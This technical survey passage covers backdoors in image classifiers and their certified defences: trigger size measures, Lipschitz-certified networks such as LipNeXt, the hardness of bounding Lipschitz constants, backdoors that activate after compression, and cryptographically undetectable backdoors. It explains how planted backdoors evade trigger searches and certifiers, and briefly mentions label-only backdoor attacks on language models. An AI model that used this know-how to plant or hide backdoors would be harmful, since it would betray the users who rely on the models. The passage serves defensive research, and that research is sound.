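A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, here between 0 and 1. A 4 × 4 patch changes 48 of them by at most 1 each, so it moves the image by a Euclidean distance of up to √48, or about 6.9. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255, which few people would notice, moves the image by √3,072 · 8/255, or about 1.7. Grond's invisible trigger has about this strength.

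The patch is therefore up to four times as large as the faint pattern in Euclidean distance. But the faint pattern is larger by mask size, the measure that Neural Cleanse uses. The patch has a mask of size 16. The faint pattern changes each color by 8/255, which requires a mask value of at least 8/255 because the color being blended in differs from the original by at most 1. Over 1,024 pixels, these values add up to at least 32.

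| Measure | 4 × 4 patch | 8/255 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | up to 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Sum of mask values | 16 | at least 32 |
| Largest change to one color value | up to 1 | 0.03 |

Euclidean distance squares each change before adding, so a few large changes count for more than many tiny ones. As a limit on Euclidean sensitivity gets stricter, it rules out a faint pattern made of many tiny changes long before it rules out a patch made of a few large ones. A search for small masks is more likely to find the patch than the pattern.

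*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the guarantee in a general form that also works with other measures. If the defender measures changes to both the image and the scores by their largest single entry, the radius becomes γ/(2L), with L defined in the same way. A network certified up to 8/255 by this measure resists the faint pattern on every certified image, but the guarantee covers a patch only if the patch changes no color value by more than 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz-based methods as the clear state of the art at this limit on CIFAR-10.

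### Networks built for certification

To get a useful radius, designers fix L in advance. They usually limit every layer's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, which keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1, and then train the network to produce large leads. With L = 1, certifying a radius of 0.42 requires a lead of 0.6.

The best designs rely on orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) proved in *LipNeXt* that if a convolution filter acts on one channel, wraps around at the edges and preserves all distances, it must have exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and, if the weight is −1, flip the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore replaces convolutions with shifts and mixes the channels using orthogonal matrices.

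The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025, on CIFAR-10. Both networks were trained on additional computer-generated images. The last column gives the result of the calculation above for LipNeXt.

| Radius | BRONet, certified accuracy | LipNeXt, certified accuracy | Highest possible attack success against LipNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 87.2% | 92.7% | no limit |
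| 0.14 | 78.3% | 81.7% | 20% |
| 0.28 | 67.4% | 68.6% | 35% |
| 0.42 | 54.5% | 55.8% | 49% |

LipNeXt's clean accuracy is close to the 93% to 94% of the ordinary ResNet-18 networks in most backdoor studies, though it needs 512 million weights. Its guarantees cover only small changes. A radius of 0.42 is a quarter of the faint pattern's distance and a sixteenth of the patch's. It covers a change of just under two steps out of 255 in every color value, or a 4 × 4 patch that changes each color by at most 15 steps. The smallest trigger compared earlier, the color reduction that Tajalli and colleagues measured at 0.53, lies outside this radius. Some images have larger guaranteed radii, but for nearly half the guarantee does not extend even to 0.42.

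On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion weights reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. Hu and colleagues trained another for radius 1, which reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. On larger images, the same radius covers a smaller change per color value when the change is spread across the whole image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, a radius of 1 doesn't cover a change of one step out of 255 in every color value.

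The main alternative is randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote among the network's answers. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean distance. Smoothing can certify robustness at larger radii on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists a 2020 smoothing method with certified accuracies of 45.0% at radius 1 and 28.0% at radius 2. However, Hu and colleagues note that smoothing requires running the network thousands of times per image and has a small chance of certifying an image wrongly.

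The sensitivity of a transformer's attention layers is hard to bound, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why ordinary networks get weak guarantees

A defender could also take an ordinary downloaded network and use the full product of its layers' spectral norms as an upper bound on L. This bound is valid but usually far too high. Consider

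f(x) = max(0, 3x₁) + max(0, 4x₂) + max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

In any region, the slope of f is the sum of the arrows (3, 0), (0, 4) and (−1, −1) that belong to active neurons. The steepest slope is the sum of the first two, (3, 4), which has length 5, so L is 5. The spectral norms are 4.14 for the first layer and √3 for the step that adds the neurons' outputs. Their product, 7.2, is too high because it allows for all three neurons adding to the slope at once, while the third arrow partly cancels the other two.

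Layers can also cancel each other. If one layer triples x₁ and divides x₂ by three, and the next does the reverse, the image comes out unchanged, but the product of the norms is 9. These overestimates multiply with depth. If the bound for each of ten pairs of layers were too high by the factor in the first example, 7.2 / 5, the bound for the whole network would be about 37 times too high and the certified radius about 37 times too small.

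Computing L exactly would avoid this, but it is hard even for small networks. For a network like f, L is the length of the longest arrow that can be made by adding some of the neurons' arrows. Three neurons give eight combinations to check, and 512 neurons give more than 10¹⁵⁴. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) proved in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that deciding whether L reaches a given threshold is NP-complete for exactly this kind of network, even if each neuron has at most nine nonzero weights, all whole numbers.

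Their result sharpens a series of earlier ones. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for general two-layer ReLU networks. A rough estimate would often be enough for a defender, but Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, showed that even rough estimates are hard to guarantee for two common measures of distance. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee, for every network, an estimate within a factor that grows almost as fast as the size of the network's description. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports that for three-layer networks, guaranteeing an estimate within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard.

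These theorems concern the worst case, which a supply-chain attacker can choose, but the defender doesn't have to solve it. A network whose bound is too high to be useful gets no certificate, and a cautious buyer can refuse it. The buyer should compute the bound from the delivered weights rather than trust the supplier's figure. Rounding also matters, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) studies certificates for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic.

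### When the weights change afterward

A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, but users often compress a network to save memory. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained backdoors that stay inactive until the network is compressed. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, a white 4 × 4 square produced the target label on 10.0% of images before compression. Replacing the last layer's weights with a slightly simpler approximation raised this to 98.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%. A trigger search before compression would have found little evidence of the backdoor.

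Evans and Tanner apply the margin argument to the weights instead of the image. If Lθ measures how fast the scores for a given image can change with the weights, a change Δθ can alter the label only if

γ ≤ √2 · Lθ · ‖Δθ‖.

They also derive the exact smallest change for a single layer, provided that the later layers are locally invertible. For the last layer, the bound equals this minimum. The smallest change that erases the lead γ then has length γ / (√2 · ‖z‖), where z is the vector of features entering that layer. With a lead of 6 and features of length 10, this is 0.42. In small test networks with several layers, the bound was much closer to the exact minimum than the worst case would suggest.

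The bound was looser in ResNet-18. For one image with a lead of 2.55, it limited the drop from pruning 10% of the weights to 1.61, which was too small to change the label. The label changed at 17%, where the bound allowed a drop of 72.9. Evans and Tanner call the lower threshold provable, but they estimated Lθ from the slope at particular weight settings, and the slope could be steeper between them. A proof would need an upper bound on the slope. In any case, a buyer who plans to compress a network should test the compressed version.

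### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some attacks evade detection because nobody has designed the right detector yet, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that others evade every efficient detector, as long as certain mathematical problems are hard. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell backdoored networks from honestly trained ones noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

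A black-box tester can only feed the network inputs and see its outputs, while a white-box tester also has all the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that undetectability against a white-box tester is the stronger property, because that tester can do everything a black-box tester can.

The theorem covers every training method for black-box testers. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

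The white-box theorem is narrower and covers only random Fourier feature networks, which sort inputs into two classes and have one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. The theorem assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer. Under that assumption, for any data and any ε > 0, a dishonest trainer can produce a network with an undetectable backdoor. With a secret key, the trainer can flip the answer for any input by changing about d^ε of its d numbers and moving it a Euclidean distance of about d^ε. The trainer can use the prescribed data and algorithm and only has to tamper with the random numbers.

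Any refinement of trigger search or weight analysis that reliably detected these backdoors would also solve the lattice problems efficiently. But the white-box networks are much simpler than modern image classifiers, and the theorem describes what happens as networks grow without giving the size at which detection becomes hard in practice.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that somebody without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the lattice-based backdoor's own. The backdoor is hidden, but it gives its owner no special power over the network, because the network was already easy to fool.

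*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and transformers, under a different hardness assumption. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate ranged from 93.5% to 99.6%. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection. The proof compares the backdoored network with clean networks that have added random noise, rather than with normally trained networks. The paper argues that it is unjustified to reject a noisy network that works properly. A buyer might still prefer to reject it, and the theorem doesn't cover that policy. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the theory toward modern classifiers.

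These attackers control more than the labels of some training examples, but Kaneko also tested attackers who control only the labels, on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When a secret rule was easy enough for the attacker to implant, a defender with the same number of labeled examples could reconstruct it, but when the rule was cryptographically hard, the attacker couldn't implant it and the defender couldn't reconstruct it.

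### Ruling out triggers that no search can find

Goldwasser and colleagues see their result as a major obstacle to certifying robustness. Suppose an honest training method produces networks that no small change to the input can fool, but also allows an undetectable backdoor with small triggers. An efficient certifier that approved the honest networks would also have to approve the backdoored ones, even though a small trigger can fool them, because otherwise it could be used to tell the two apart.

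Conversely, if an efficient certifier that never certifies falsely can certify the networks that a training method honestly produces, that method can't have an undetectable backdoor with triggers inside the certified radius. One such certifier multiplies the layers' Lipschitz constants and measures the leads on clean images. With it, an honest LipNeXt network reaches 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. A backdoored version with a trigger smaller than that radius that worked on half of the images outside the target class couldn't reach that accuracy, however well the backdoor was hidden. The defender doesn't have to find the trigger, because the proof covers every change within the radius.

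This doesn't contradict the undetectability theorems. Among the networks they cover, neither clean nor backdoored ones can get a certificate large enough to exclude the trigger. A buyer who accepts only certified networks is therefore protected against small triggers, but must reject nearly all ordinary networks, including clean ones.

### Why large triggers remain

An attacker who wants the network to be certified can use a trigger larger than the certified radius. In a network with L = 1, a lead of 0.6 is enough to certify a radius of 0.42. A 4 × 4 patch can change the input by up to 6.9, which can reduce a label's lead by up to √2 · 6.9, or 9.8. The limit on sensitivity therefore easily allows a patch backdoor, though it doesn't show that training would succeed in planting one.

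Better training can't extend the radius indefinitely, because two images with different labels can't both have a certified radius larger than half the distance between them. To certify every image against the patch, images of different classes would have to be at least 13.9 apart. Some small changes should also alter the label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the example of a horizontal line at the top of a handwritten 1. A six-pixel line moves a grayscale image by at most √6, or about 2.4, much less than the color patch does. The paper also notes that certification doesn't help when the trigger is a physical object or an ordinary feature of the scene, because the triggered image isn't a slightly altered version of a clean one.

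A large trigger can also prevent images from being certified. In *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021), backdoored networks were as accurate and as certifiable as normal ones on clean images. Adding the trigger reduced the share of certified images by up to 85 percentage points. An attacker could use such a trigger to overload a system that hands uncertified images to a person or a backup.

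Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing, which averages a network's output over random noise, removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, even if the attacker designed the network. If a score lies between −1 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.8/σ, so a score of 1 can't change sign within a distance of 1.25σ. For this simple bound to cover the patch, σ would have to be about 5.5 on a scale where colors run from 0 to 1, which would completely hide the picture. Tighter bounds require less noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can still choose a larger trigger.

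*CBD* (2023) certifies detection rather than robustness. Its guarantee covers strong attacks, whose triggers keep working when the input is disturbed, whereas robustness certificates cover attacks that are weak enough to fail. This guarantee might cover some of the large triggers that a Lipschitz limit allows.

A limit on sensitivity also doesn't protect against backdoors that keep the output from changing, because a Lipschitz constant allows very different inputs to get nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues showed how a trainer can choose a network's random first layer so that adding a secret pattern to any input leaves the output almost the same. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly distinguish this layer from one chosen honestly, and finding two such inputs without the secret pattern is as hard as breaking standard cryptographic assumptions. The later layers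 in their construction obey strict limits on sensitivity.
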